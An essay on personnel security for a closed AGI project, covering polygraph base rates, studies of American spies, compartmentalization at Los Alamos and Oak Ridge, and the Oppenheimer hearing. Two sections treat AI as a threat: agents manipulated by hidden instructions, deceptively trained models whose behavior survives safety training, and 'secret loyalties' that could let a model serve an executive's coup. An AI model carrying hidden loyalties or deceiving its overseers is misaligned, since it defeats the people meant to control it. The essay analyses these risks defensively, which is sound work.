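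*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by a National Research Council committee, describes a hypothetical case in which 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, take a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person 90% of the time. The committee thought real polygraph screening was less accurate. Whoever runs the test must choose a threshold, the score at which a person fails.

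| | Strict threshold | Relaxed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent employees who fail for each spy caught | about 200 | about 20 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the strict threshold, the agency catches eight of the ten spies but has to pick them out of 1,606 people who failed. With the relaxed threshold, nearly all the innocent employees pass, but so do eight of the spies. The relaxed test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but an agency that tested nobody and declared everyone innocent would be right 99.9% of the time.

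A short formula shows where the trouble comes from. Let *b* be the share of spies among the people tested (the base rate), *s* the share of spies who fail, and *f* the share of innocent people who fail. Then

$$\frac{\text{innocent people who fail}}{\text{spies who fail}} = \frac{f\,(1-b)}{s\,b}$$

For the strict threshold, *b* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, so about 200 innocent people fail for each spy caught. To lower that ratio to one while still catching 80% of the spies, only about one innocent person in 1,250 could fail, instead of about one in six.

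The same test does much better on criminal suspects. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, 83% of those who fail the strict test are guilty. The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the ratio far more than the test's threshold or accuracy does. It also stressed that this holds for any screening method of similar accuracy.

Suppose a closed AGI project has 2,000 staff, two of whom are spies. The strict test would probably catch one or two of them and fail about 320 innocent people, nearly a sixth of the staff. If a secret had already leaked and only 50 people knew it, including the leaker, about eight innocent people would fail and come under suspicion, but investigators could realistically look into each of them. The test would therefore be more useful after a leak than for routine screening, and more useful still if the project had let few people know the secret.

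Polygraph screening is probably less accurate in practice than the table suggests. The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, but screening questions are vaguer. An employee asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may be unsure what counts. Some evidence also suggests that truthful members of stigmatized groups can show the responses that examiners expect from liars. This is a particular worry for a project with many foreign-born researchers, some of whom will expect suspicion. Spies have also passed polygraphs, including Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who did so in 1986 and 1991 while selling secrets to Moscow.

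The committee concluded that the polygraph is not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It thought the test could still deter some people and prompt others to confess, as long as they believe it works. But officials who also believe it works may relax other precautions. The committee advised that if agencies use the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation. The 2017 directive accordingly forbids adverse action based on polygraph readings alone.

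The 200-to-1 figure does not apply to vetting as a whole. Much of an investigation is checking facts, and a false identity or an undisclosed job with a foreign government is far stronger evidence than a raised heart rate. Investigators also look for debt and careless handling of documents, which are much more common than espionage. A second check can also reduce the number of innocent people flagged for each spy. If the 1,606 people who failed took another equally accurate test, with errors independent of the first test's, about six spies and 256 innocent people would fail both, or about 40 innocent people for each spy. Errors are rarely independent, though, since someone who is anxious in one interview will probably be anxious in the next. The committee found no serious research on combining methods in this way.

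Facts about an applicant also pose a base-rate problem. Plenty of loyal people have debts, relatives abroad or a grudge against their manager, so these are weak evidence by themselves of who will spy. Because the directive resolves doubt against the applicant, it works rather like a strict threshold and excludes many people who would never have leaked anything.

### When and why American spies turned

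The longest-running public study of convicted American spies is a series by the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the Department of Defense set up after John Walker's arrest in 1985. Walker joined the Navy in the 1950s. He began selling codes to the Soviet Union about a decade later, when a bar he owned was losing money, so a check on him as a recruit could not have found that debt.

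*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), the fourth study in the series, covers 209 Americans and groups them by when they began spying. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 51% were 40 or older when they started and only 16% were under 30. Of those who began in the 1980s, more than half were under 30, many of them servicemen who often failed at espionage. Sixty percent of the 1990-or-later group volunteered. Of those who were recruited, foreign intelligence services recruited 60%, and family or friends recruited the rest.

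Their motives changed as well. Money was a motive for 28% of the recent group, compared with 45% of those who began in the 1980s. Divided loyalties came next at 22%, followed by disgruntlement and a wish to please someone. About two-thirds received no payment. Most American spies (65%) were born in the United States, according to Secrecy News's report on Herbig's 2008 study.

These ages suggest that most spies turned well into their working lives. Martin and Mercer (2025) likewise write in *I'm Sorry Dave* that most known insiders become a danger only after they join, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. The atomic spies Fuchs, Greenglass and Koval were different. They had communist ties before they joined the Manhattan Project, and a better entry check might have found them. A closed AGI project that put all its effort into the entry check would guard mainly against people like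 them.

Later checks therefore deserve more attention than they get in most debates, but they have a large gap. Continuous vetting is good at detecting an arrest or a sudden debt. Many spies were never paid, however, so looking for unexplained payments would not find them. Vetting would also miss a growing sympathy for another country or anger over a canceled project unless these led to something in a database. Colleagues and managers are better placed to notice these changes. The project needs them to report their concerns, and they will be reluctant to do so if a report usually ends the other person's career.

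Herbig's data cannot show how well vetting works. They cover people the authorities identified, so they leave out spies who were never caught and would-be spies rejected by an entry check. If entry checks worked very well, most known spies would be people who turned after entry, because the checks would have removed the rest. The study also has no comparison group of cleared employees who had similar debts or grievances but did not spy. Some of the 209 had no clearance when they began spying, so no clearance check would have reached them, and this group has grown since 1990.

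Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, call personnel security immature compared with cybersecurity and describe the evidence on insider risk as "flimsy". Practitioners rely on custom and are still looking for valid warning signs. Research has linked narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism to a slightly higher risk of insider behavior. Because spies are so rare, a personality test for these traits would mostly flag people who aren't spies.

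### AI agents as insiders

*I'm Sorry Dave* mainly proposes that organizations should treat AI systems as possible insiders too. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by using legitimate access in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity". An AI agent that writes code for a project may have access to more of the project's files than any employee. An outsider who manipulates the agent with hidden instructions could get much the same help from it as from a recruited engineer.

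One proposal for vetting AI agents includes protections for before and after an organization grants access. Before granting access, the organization can test a model for honesty and resistance to manipulation, and look into who trained it and on what data. A public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could also keep something like a criminal record for models. After granting access, the organization can log what the agent does, watch for unusual behavior, and have models from different suppliers check one another's work. It should also prevent "privilege creep", in which an employee or agent gains new permissions without losing old ones.

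The comparison is most useful for access and monitoring, since these controls do not depend on why the insider misbehaves. It is weaker for entry checks, because researchers can test a model thousands of times before they trust it, which they cannot do with a job applicant. But a model may still behave differently once it is in use. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained models to act deceptively in certain circumstances, and later safety training failed to remove the behavior.

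AI models also differ from employees in that they can be copied. A project with 10,000 employees might have ten spies among them, but if it runs 10,000 copies of one model with a hidden flaw, every copy has that flaw. Using models from several suppliers reduces this danger, but the project then has to trust several suppliers. A closed project would therefore leave a serious gap in its security if it vetted its researchers for eight months but gave an agent their combined permissions in an afternoon.

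### The theft of the vetting files

Vetting also creates files that must themselves be kept secret, because they record the weaknesses of the people who passed. Until 2019 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, ran most background investigations. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen the investigation records of 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million had applied for a background investigation, and most of the others were applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, which, unlike passwords, can't be changed. They had logged in with a contractor's stolen credentials. American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility.

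A completed Standard Form 86 can help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to recruit and how. It lists a person's debts, past drug use, relatives abroad and foreign friends, and it includes addresses. A service can search millions of these forms for people who have both access and a problem it could exploit. A missing file can also expose a spy. OPM held diplomats' records while the CIA kept its own, so a supposed diplomat with no OPM file might be an intelligence officer. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew some officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution. No public case shows a foreign service using the stolen files to recruit someone, but such a case would be hard to detect.

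The danger would be more concentrated for an AI project, whose files might cover only a few thousand people, nearly all of them worth approaching. The project could reduce the damage by keeping the files off internet-connected networks, deleting details once an adjudicator has decided, and asking only questions whose answers it needs. Government reform is moving in a somewhat different direction. The Performance Accountability Council wants to combine vetting records in a single repository, which should speed up transfers between agencies but would also put more of the records in one place.

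### Adapting government checks to AI laboratories

Gekker and colleagues make the fullest recent case for bringing government vetting into private AI laboratories. They point to the gaps in commercial checks and note that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. Cleared staff could also receive classified warnings about the spies and hackers who target their company, which would help even if vetting caught nobody.

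The agenda describes two ways to do this. The government could extend the full clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or it could run only parts of that process, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The shorter version looks better suited to most of the staff. It would target foreign intelligence ties, the danger companies are least able to assess themselves, and it could leave out much of the private information that made the OPM files so valuable. Either version would need new legal rules on which companies must take part and what the government may do with what it learns.

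Two of the agenda's examples support vetting less than they seem to. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files about three years after the company hired him, so a check only at hiring would probably have come too early. The other example, North Koreans who apply for jobs under stolen identities, is more a reason to check identities in person than to require a clearance.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted gave background checks a middling score. Fourteen workshop participants rated the importance of 68 possible projects, and seven other experts estimated the effort each would take. To measure cost-effectiveness, the researchers divided importance by effort and then by one plus the number of existing efforts. Background checks ranked eleventh on this measure. The agenda lists them tenth because it omits a higher-scoring project on security audits, which was already on its list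 of the most important projects.

Background checks scored 24.2 for importance, compared with 46.9 for the top-ranked project, a national deterrence strategy. The scoring exaggerates differences at the top, since a rating of five out of five counted as 100 points and a rating of four as only 10. An average of 24 could come from three or four experts giving a five while the rest were fairly indifferent. The experts did disagree more than usual about background checks. The standard deviation of their ratings was 1.13 on the five-point scale, compared with an average of 0.89 across all the projects. The exact rank means little because so few people rated them.

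The agenda also warns that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research, make a laboratory less attractive to top talent and create single points of failure. For example, if only three engineers are allowed to repair a system, one resignation may stop the work, and a foreign intelligence service has only three people to study. Gekker and colleagues recommend matching the depth of the check to the sensitivity of the role, but do not estimate how many researchers a laboratory would lose.

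## Compartmentalization: what is gained and lost when staff know only their part

Vetting is meant to identify people who would betray a project. Compartmentalization limits what they can take even if vetting misses them, because a spy who sees only one part of the work can give away little else.

Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose that a project has two undetected spies among its 2,000 staff, and that managers have divided its secrets into ten equally valuable compartments with 200 people in each. Without compartments, the spies could take everything. With them, they could take about 19% on average: two compartments in most cases, and one if they happened to work in the same place. In general, if there are *k* compartments and *m* spies placed at random, the spies can expect to reach this share of the secrets:

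$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^m$$

The project gets this protection without putting innocent employees under suspicion, as a strict polygraph test would.

Some people have to see across compartments to run the project, however. If 100 of the 2,000 staff can see everything, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one spy is among them, and the average loss rises to about 27%. The real loss would probably be higher, because a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit those 100 people first. Secrets also differ in value, so a spy confined to one compartment can still do most of the damage if that compartment holds the key method.

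### Groves's rule

General Groves made compartmentalization the basis of security in the Manhattan Project. His rule, he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), was that each person should know everything they needed for their job and nothing else. According to the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque, nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist on the project, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that senior people at the Oak Ridge uranium plants knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the people under them did not know what the work was for.

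Groves defended compartmentalization as good management as well as good security. He thought it kept scientists at their own tasks and reminded them that the project existed to make a weapon, not to satisfy their curiosity. According to Goldberg's *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), Groves considered the scientists' work only one of many critical components. Much of the rest was construction and factory work, where knowing more about the whole project may add little. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who oversaw the plants under Groves, told a story that supports this in *The Road to Trinity* (1987). Young local women with no scientific training operated the machines that separated uranium at Oak Ridge, and they beat a team of scientists in a production race because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials.

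As a security measure, compartmentalization had mixed results in the Manhattan Project. Despite the size of the workforce, the American public learned of the bomb only when the government announced the attack on Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union had known for years. What each spy gave away depended heavily on his job. Greenglass could describe little beyond the parts he machined, while Koval could report on much more because his safety job gave him access across compartments.

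### The open laboratory at Los Alamos

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wanted his scientists to talk freely with one another, and in return he accepted tight controls on contact with the outside. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* reports that by June 1943 his policy let anyone get written material if it would help them work better or keep secrets more easily. The laboratory did not regulate conversation, though it urged people to think before they spoke.

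The laboratory also began a technical colloquium, soon held weekly, where scientists from different groups discussed the work as a whole. Groves complained that it covered too much of the wider project. Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still barred discussion of production schedules and engineering details from Oak Ridge and the Chicago laboratory, although the Department of Energy calls this information vital to Los Alamos.

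Openness probably helped most in the summer of 1944, after measurements showed that plutonium from the production reactors would not work in the simpler gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another. Oppenheimer reorganized much of the laboratory around implosion within weeks, and scientists who already knew the problem could change jobs quickly. Nobody can say how long the change would have taken under Groves's rule.

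Feynman describes taking over a group of young Army technicians who ran IBM calculating machines. Nobody had told them what their numbers meant, and they had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to explain the purpose of the work. The technicians then began to invent better methods and to work at night without supervision, and they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. The explanation was not the only cause. Feynman had also replaced a manager who had become absorbed in playing with the machines, and the group had learned to run two or three problems through them at once.

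The harm from openness is harder to measure. Fuchs and Hall both spied from this laboratory, and the Department of Energy concludes from their cases that security concerns were justified. But both men worked on implosion, so even a strict need-to-know rule would have let them learn much of what they gave away. A project can't easily withhold its central secret from the people it hires to work on it, as Peierls had pointed out when he recruited Fuchs.

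Staff also neglected rules that were inconvenient. Night patrols at Los Alamos collected about 30 documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock up. After the war, according to Feynman, the physicist who decided which papers to declassify got tired of walking to the guarded library vault, so he put copies of all its documents in nine filing cabinets in his office, all with the same combination. Feynman guessed that it was 27-18-28, the first six digits of the mathematical constant *e*.

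### Szilard's claim of an 18-month delay

The physicist Leo Szilard, whom the Army had kept under surveillance during the war, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by 18 months. He said that in 1940 and 1941 American physicists worked on separate pieces of the uranium problem and could not compare results, so they failed to see that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. British scientists, who could talk to one another, did see it and told the United States in mid-1941. Szilard thought that if the Americans had seen it in the fall of 1940, they would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe in June 1944.

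According to the Nuclear Museum, the British MAUD report gave Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led American wartime research, the proof they had been waiting for. An American review confirmed by early December 1941 that a bomb was possible in theory. Secrecy had slowed the spread of British findings. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, had locked earlier British papers in his safe without showing them to its members.

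Other facts make the 18 months doubtful. Some American physicists were not looking for a bomb. When the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant visited Enrico Fermi in the spring of 1941, he found Fermi interested only in whether a reactor would work. The British were also less open than Szilard suggested. A calculation by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had started the British project, but officials at first kept both men off the committee examining it because they were foreign-born.

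The delay also came before Groves took charge in September 1942, so it is poor evidence about his rule. After that, the pace depended largely on how fast factories could produce uranium-235 and plutonium. Szilard's testimony is better read as a warning about compartmentalizing a field in its early stage, when nobody yet knows which facts belong together. He supported some secrecy himself, and in 1939 he had pressed his colleagues to keep their results on chain reactions from Germany, which Fermi had opposed.

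### Uranium in water at Oak Ridge

Besides causing delay, the rule put workers in danger. When a uranium-235 atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If enough of the material is close together, the reaction sustains itself and can give off a deadly burst of radiation. Water greatly reduces the amount needed, because it slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily.

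The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and reasoned that the Oak Ridge plant would never hold that much purified material. In Feynman's account, nobody there knew about the effect of water. The danger came to light because the staff could not measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, even with written instructions from Los Alamos, and the physicist Emilio Segrè asked to go and see why. The Army first refused, since its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place. When Segrè was let in, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said yes, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode. The workers were alarmed, and the Army took this as proof that nobody should have told them anything.

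Oppenheimer had Segrè inspect the whole plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be in one place. Robert Christy's group worked on solutions and Feynman's on dry powder. Christy then caught pneumonia, so Feynman took both sets of results to Oak Ridge, where he found more danger than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed the boxes of uranium in one room, but not the uranium on the other side of the same wall.

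A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the plant's staff what to do without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow rules they did not understand. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

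*Feynman's War* (Galison, 1998) confirms the main events from declassified papers, though Feynman told his war stories to amuse and the historian Wellerstein (2014), in *Feynman and the Bomb*, considers them poor guides to what he actually did. Christy fell ill in April 1944. Feynman inspected the plant, wrote his report overnight, and presented it on April 25 to Colonel Nichols, a Lieutenant Zumwalt and others. He told them that they could safely store any amount of natural uranium. If half of the uranium was uranium-235, however, the safe limit in water was only 350 grams, unless they added cadmium to absorb neutrons. He also warned that floods could bring water to material that was safe when dry. The argument with the colonel seems to rest on Feynman's word alone, though he names Zumwalt as the officer who took him to it.

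Galison's account also qualifies Feynman's point about rules. Feynman gave the engineers many rules, specifying weights and amounts of cadmium for each building. They needed the explanation for cases the rules did not cover, such as the plant they had not yet built. They did not need to know how the bomb worked, so the Army could protect the workers by revealing some elementary physics and keeping the rest secret.

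Under a need-to-know rule, an official decides in advance what a worker needs to know. The officials at Oak Ridge did not understand the danger themselves, so they could not tell that the workers needed to know about it. But explaining a danger does not prevent every accident. In June 1958, when the physics was well known, enriched uranium solution drained into a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation.

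### What an AI project could divide

Model weights are the easiest of an AI project's secrets to confine. A researcher can send a model questions and study its answers, as customers do, without being able to copy the weights. Access to the computing cluster is also fairly easy to divide. Managers can let each team start and inspect only its own training runs, which limits both sabotage and theft.

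The training recipe is harder to split. It includes the choice of data, the order of the training stages, and how the model is rewarded for good answers. Managers can assign each part to a different team, but the parts affect one another, and an engineer investigating a failed run may have to look at all of them. Compartmentalization also wastes computing power. If four teams can't see one another's results and each tests the same ten methods, the project runs 40 experiments when ten would have been enough.

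AI companies already use some of these barriers. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI staff working on o1, the company's first reasoning model, had to check that a colleague was inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, summarizes the newspaper's later findings. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park, California, that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI, which fired two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, has "tented spaces", turnstiles, and different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses access controls and monitors insider risk.

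Meta's building is closer to Los Alamos than to Oak Ridge, because the barrier surrounds the researchers as a group. It keeps out the rest of a very large company, but it would not stop a spy who gets a job in the lab. How freely people inside share their results is not public.

Some safety work fits easily into compartments. A biologist can test whether a finished model helps people make a pathogen without learning how the company trained it. Looking for a goal that a model conceals is harder to compartmentalize. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. One failure is weak evidence, but a safety team that receives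 only the finished model would be in the fourth team's position.

Danger can also come from combining changes. Suppose one team trains a model to keep trying when a task fails, and another gives it internet access. Each team might test its own change and find it harmless, while the model with both changes keeps looking for ways around a security barrier. Similarly, the boxes on either side of the wall at Oak Ridge were dangerous because of what was in the next room.

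### Hidden control of a model

Compartments could also hide wrongdoing by the people in charge. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. One route is a "secret loyalty", in which a model appears to serve its institution but actually works for someone else, most likely an executive of the project. If the government and the military then adopted the model widely, that person could use it to stage a coup. The model could also make its successors loyal to the same person.

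According to the Forethought report, secretly building a loyalty into a model would have been very difficult with the AI of early 2025, because it took a lot of technical work that other people would notice. It is likely to become easier, according to the report, once AI systems do the research and fewer humans watch. Auditors might also miss the loyalty because they lack access to the model's internals or its training data, and a project could refuse that access on grounds of national security.

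Strict compartments could remove human witnesses in much the same way, even before AI does the research. One team might prepare examples in which the model obeys a certain group of officials, believing that another team will add legal limits. A third might run the training without reading the data, and a fourth might test only for other dangers. Each team's task would seem plausible, and the rules would forbid the teams to discuss their work with each other. The leaders who stood to gain would also decide who needed to know. Most of the Manhattan Project's very large workforce did not know what they were building.

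On the other hand, the same barriers would obstruct a foreign agent or rogue engineer who tried to plant a secret loyalty in the model, since neither could easily reach both the training data and the tests. Compartments therefore protect better against sabotage by infiltrators or rogue staff than against abuse by the project's leaders. No model with such a loyalty is publicly known, and it is unclear how easily auditors could find one. But a closed project would give the same few people control over both its capabilities and its secrets, so its owners have more reason to worry about this than an ordinary company does.

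The project could keep its compartments and clear selected reviewers to see across them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several bodies that could do this in a government project. Technical teams would report to the project's leadership, an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team. They would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to block the training of new models. Safety teams would meet regularly to compare results, and employees could raise concerns anonymously through a surrogate. Davidson and colleagues add audits aimed specifically at secret loyalties, and want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, a condition that a single closed project could not meet.

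This reply answers most of the objection if the reviewers are independent and can inspect the work themselves. Staff reports alone would not be enough. The Oak Ridge staff could not have reported the danger of uranium in water because they did not know about it; Segrè found it by walking through the plant. Reviewers of an AI project would need to read the training data and logs directly, with tools good enough to search them, and leaders should not be able to fire the reviewers for what they find.

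Such reviewers would also be valuable targets for a foreign service, much as Koval's safety job was valuable to Soviet intelligence. The project could reduce that risk by keeping the group small, letting members inspect material only on machines that cannot export it, and requiring two of them to work together. It would still have to trust them more than almost anyone else on the staff, so it would need a way to judge whether they are trustworthy.

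## Loyalty tests and the 1954 Oppenheimer hearing

The people a closed project trusts most could also do it the most harm, so its owners may want to know whether those people are loyal, as well as whether they have debts or a false name. After the Second World War, the United States tested the loyalty of its whole civil service. In 1954 it used a mixture of loyalty and security rules to deny a clearance to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos.

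### From disloyalty to security risk

In the Hatch Act of 1939, Congress barred federal employees from belonging to organizations that advocated overthrowing the government. *The Federal Employee Loyalty-Security Program*, a law review critique, traces the later loyalty programs to that rule.

President Truman went much further in March 1947 with Executive Order 9835. Officials had to check every civilian employee and applicant, and a loyalty board could dismiss someone if it had "reasonable grounds" to believe them disloyal. The evidence could include "sympathetic association" with any group on a list that the Attorney General kept. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard to reasonable doubt about someone's loyalty.

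The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the Manhattan Project's work in 1947, had its own rule under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act required an investigation of the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who would see Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, which is secret from the moment it exists. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept that phrase. A physicist could therefore lose access because of bad character or dangerous friends, even if nobody doubted their loyalty.

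President Eisenhower extended this approach to the whole government in April 1953 with Executive Order 10450, which required that a person's employment be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". The order listed drunkenness, drug addiction, dishonesty, mental illness and "sexual perversion" among the grounds for concern, along with anything that could expose a person to pressure. Agencies used it to dismiss thousands of gay employees without having to show that any of them was disloyal.

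| Rule | What officials had to decide | If the evidence was evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 9835 (1947) | Are there reasonable grounds to believe the person disloyal? | The person usually stayed |
| The same order as amended in 1951 | Is there a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty? | The person went |
| Atomic Energy Acts (1946 and 1954) | Given the person's character, associations and loyalty, would access endanger the country? | The AEC used its judgment |
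| Executive Order 10450 (1953) | Is employing the person clearly consistent with national security? | The person went |

There are good reasons to look beyond loyalty when screening staff. Joseph Petersen, an analyst at the National Security Agency, passed a loyalty check under Truman. In 1954 the government charged him over secret documents, some of which he had given to friends in the Dutch service. *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ*, an article from the time, presented his case as an answer to critics of Eisenhower's tougher rules. Petersen had no evident wish to harm the United States, so testing his allegiance was the wrong way to screen him.

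But the broader standard has no natural limit. Eugene Zuckert, one of the five AEC commissioners who decided the Oppenheimer case, acknowledged in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1954) that "every human being is to some degree a security risk", because anyone who feels pain or loves their family is open to pressure. Officials then have to decide how much risk is too much for a particular job.

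### What the Truman program found

By mid-1952 Truman's loyalty program had checked more than four million employees and applicants. Loyalty boards had charged about 9,000 of them, held nearly 3,000 hearings, and dismissed or refused to hire 378, about one in 10,000 of those checked. None of these cases led to the discovery of a spy. Seth Richardson, who chaired the Loyalty Review Board, had told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that the FBI had checked three million people without finding a single case of espionage. The count of 378 leaves out the much larger number who resigned or withdrew applications while under investigation, some of whom had probably done nothing more than join a suspect organization.

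Defenders of the program could say that it aimed to keep disloyal people out, not to catch spies, and that nobody can count the people it deterred. It also started late. The Soviets had already shut down many of their Washington networks after Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for Soviet intelligence, went to the FBI in 1945. But Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, was still passing documents to Moscow in 1949. Investigators found her through decoded Soviet cables, which showed what Moscow had received and did more to identify her than questions about anyone's politics.

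The loyalty boards could also reach their findings without showing the accused any evidence. Dorothy Bailey, a federal employee, admitted that she had briefly belonged to the American League for Peace and Democracy and denied the other allegations. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Bailey v. Richardson* (1950), only witnesses she had brought testified at her first hearing. Relying on confidential FBI reports, the board still found reasonable grounds to believe she was disloyal and barred her from civil service examinations for three years. The appeals court let her dismissal stand, though a dissenting judge wrote that the record "consists entirely of evidence in her favor".

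### Oppenheimer's clearance and the Chevalier incident

Army security officers did not want to clear Oppenheimer in 1943. The FBI had kept a file on him since March 1941. His wife, brother, sister-in-law and former fiancée had all been communists, and he had regularly given money to causes through the Communist Party, especially to the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War. In July, General Groves ordered the officers to clear Oppenheimer "irrespective of the information" they had, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". In 1947, after the FBI had investigated him again, the AEC voted unanimously to continue his clearance.

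The most damaging item in the file concerned Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley. In the winter of 1942–43, Chevalier followed Oppenheimer into his pantry and mentioned George Eltenton, an acquaintance who had worked in Russia. Chevalier said Eltenton had a way of getting technical information to Soviet scientists. In testimony printed in Time's *National Affairs*, Oppenheimer recalled answering that this was a terrible thing to do, and said that Chevalier agreed and the conversation ended there.

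Oppenheimer did not report the approach until August 1943. He then gave Eltenton's name to Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, which was probably the most useful thing he could have told him. But he withheld Chevalier's name and said the intermediary had approached three people. He named Chevalier only in December, after Groves ordered him to. By some accounts he also told Groves that the one person approached was his brother, Frank. In 1946 he told the FBI that Chevalier had approached only him, and that he had invented the other approaches to protect his friend. He held to this version for the rest of his life.

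### The hydrogen bomb and the charges

After the war Oppenheimer chaired the AEC's General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers. In October 1949, weeks after the news of the first Soviet atomic test, the commission asked the committee about a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members at the meeting advised against it, for technical, strategic and moral reasons. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue. Nobody had a workable design until Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam devised one in early 1951, and Oppenheimer then accepted that the bomb was feasible. He later irritated the Air Force by arguing for smaller nuclear weapons and for defenses against Soviet bombers, and he publicly called for more openness about the arms race.

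Lewis Strauss, a former banker and one of the original AEC commissioners, had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb. He also had a personal grievance against Oppenheimer, who, in front of a congressional committee, had mocked his objections to exporting radioactive isotopes. Eisenhower made Strauss chairman of the AEC in 1953. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history built largely on the original documents, reports that Strauss told the president he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the program.

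In November 1953 William Borden, who had run the staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The FBI judged that Borden had distorted many of the facts, though it also considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. An AEC security official called the letter "a rehash of old stuff". But Senator Joseph McCarthy was already accusing the government of sheltering communists, and the White House feared what he would do with the letter. On December 3 Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all classified information.

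Strauss met Oppenheimer on December 21 with Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, who had overseen the Oak Ridge plants during the war. They showed Oppenheimer a draft list of charges, which they did not let him take away, and discussed whether he might resign. He had less than a day to decide. He went to consult two lawyers at an office that the FBI had bugged at Strauss's request. The next day he refused to resign, because resigning would have meant agreeing that he was unfit to serve.

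Nichols sent the formal charges on December 23. Of the 24 allegations, 23 concerned Oppenheimer's left-wing associations and the Chevalier incident. The last alleged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb partly "on moral grounds", kept opposing it after Truman's decision, and persuaded other scientists not to work on it. Nichols wrote that the allegations raised questions about his veracity, conduct and loyalty "until disproved", so Oppenheimer had to disprove them.

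### A hearing on unequal terms

The hearing opened on April 12, 1954, before a Personnel Security Board of three men Strauss had chosen: Gordon Gray, the president of the University of North Carolina; Thomas Morgan, an industrialist; and Ward Evans, a chemist. It was legally an inquiry, but Roger Robb, a trial lawyer Strauss had recruited from outside the AEC, ran it much like a prosecution.

Robb got a clearance in eight days. Lloyd Garrison, who led the defense, decided in February not to apply for one and changed his mind on March 26, 17 days before the hearing. Nichols said the investigation could not be finished in time, and Garrison never got his clearance, which was partly his own mistake. But even a prompt clearance would not have entitled him to see the FBI reports in the case.

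The board spent the week before the hearing reading the files with Robb, without the defense present. It later said it had read about as many pages of files as of testimony, which ran to some 3,000 pages. Nichols had refused the defense's requests for documents, including the record of the 1947 clearance. But Robb could get a document declassified on the spot and read it aloud to a witness who had not seen it for years or had never seen it.

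Tribune's *The Inquisition of Oppenheimer* (2024) reprints an example. Robb asked whether Oppenheimer had told Pash in 1943 about a man attached to the Soviet consul. Oppenheimer did not recall doing so but would not deny it. Robb then told him the government had a recording of his voice. If Oppenheimer had read the transcript beforehand, he could have corrected himself without drama. Garrison complained afterward that in such moments "limitations of memory may have been mistaken for disingenuousness".

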